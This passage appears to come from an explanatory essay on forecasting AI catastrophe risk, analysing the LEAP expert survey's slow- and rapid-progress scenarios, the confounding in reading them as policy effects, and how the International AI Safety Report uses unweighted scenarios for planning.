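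### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

In the ninth wave of LEAP, respondents gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

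| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophe risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| In 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| In 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Under rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. They also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that three or more would.

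Other questions did not depend on a scenario. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%, to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

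At a threshold of 5%, the safeguard is worth buying under rapid progress, where the risk by 2100 is 10%, but not under slow progress, where it is 2%. A reader might also conclude that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by eight percentage points, which matters because some groups are proposing a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until 2040.

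The eight points aren't an estimate of what such a delay would achieve, because whatever makes progress rapid may also make it dangerous. Suppose the risk depends only on whether countries are racing one another, and is 11% if they are and 1% if they aren't. If they are racing in 90% of the futures with rapid progress and 10% of those with slow progress, the risk is

- 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10% under rapid progress, and
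- 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2% under slow progress.

These are exactly the panel's figures, yet a law that slowed AI without ending the race would leave the risk unchanged.

The cybercrime forecasts suggest that the experts did make inferences of this kind. The survey ended on 10 June 2026, more than five months into the year, but the medians for losses in 2026 still differed by $6 billion. Faster progress in the rest of the year might cause some of that difference. The experts may also have reasoned that, if AI is going to advance rapidly by 2030, it is probably already more useful to criminals than it seems.

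The speed of AI progress probably explains some of the gap in catastrophe risk. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. But the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, and progress could be slow until then and rapid afterwards. A policy that delays a danger doesn't necessarily prevent it. A deliberate slowdown could also be safer than an accidental one if researchers use the time well, or more dangerous if someone secretly breaks the agreement to slow down. The institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk.

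A better question would describe the policy and ask forecasters for two estimates of the risk of catastrophe, one if the policy passed by a single vote and one if it failed by a single vote. Such a narrow result would tell them little about the state of the world, so the difference between their estimates would mostly reflect the effect they expect the policy to have. The estimates would need to cover catastrophe from all causes, since slower AI might mean fewer engineered pandemics but also slower progress on vaccines.

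Even a simple forecast of the risk requires weighting the two medians. If only the two scenarios were possible, the combined risk by 2100 would exceed 5% if the chance of rapid progress exceeded 37.5%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the 23% in LEAP's first results is a predicted share of panelists. It therefore can't be used as the chance of rapid progress to get a combined risk of 3.8%.

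The calculation also leaves out the moderate scenario and anything slower than the slow one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest scenario in the first survey described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected less progress had no scenario to match their view.

### What official reports do instead

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts no probability on AI catastrophe. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. It makes no policy recommendations and warns that including a risk doesn't mean it is likely.

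According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report says that experts' views vary widely on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The report does use numerical forecasts for some more ordinary questions, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

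Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI progress from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. By 2030, progress could stall, slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate until AI matches humans at most mental work. They call all four plausible, give no probabilities and say that planning for several scenarios is "essential".

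Assessing a policy under several scenarios without assigning them probabilities avoids false precision, and it is enough when the policy is worthwhile in every scenario. Other policies still require a judgement about probability. Suppose a measure costs $5 million, prevents $30 million of harm if progress accelerates, and does nothing otherwise. It is worthwhile only if the chance of acceleration is above one in six.

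Acting in stages can make the exact probability matter less. If the government could spend 1 on preparations now, and the other 5 only once acceleration had clearly begun, the plan would be worthwhile at any chance above 4%, because

30a > 1 + 5a when a > 4%,

where a is the chance of acceleration. People who put that chance at 5% and at 50% could then support the same plan, though they would disagree about a measure that required the full payment now. The plan works only if the warning comes early enough to act on. LEAP's experts disagreed about that too, and some expected warning events to bring in protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.
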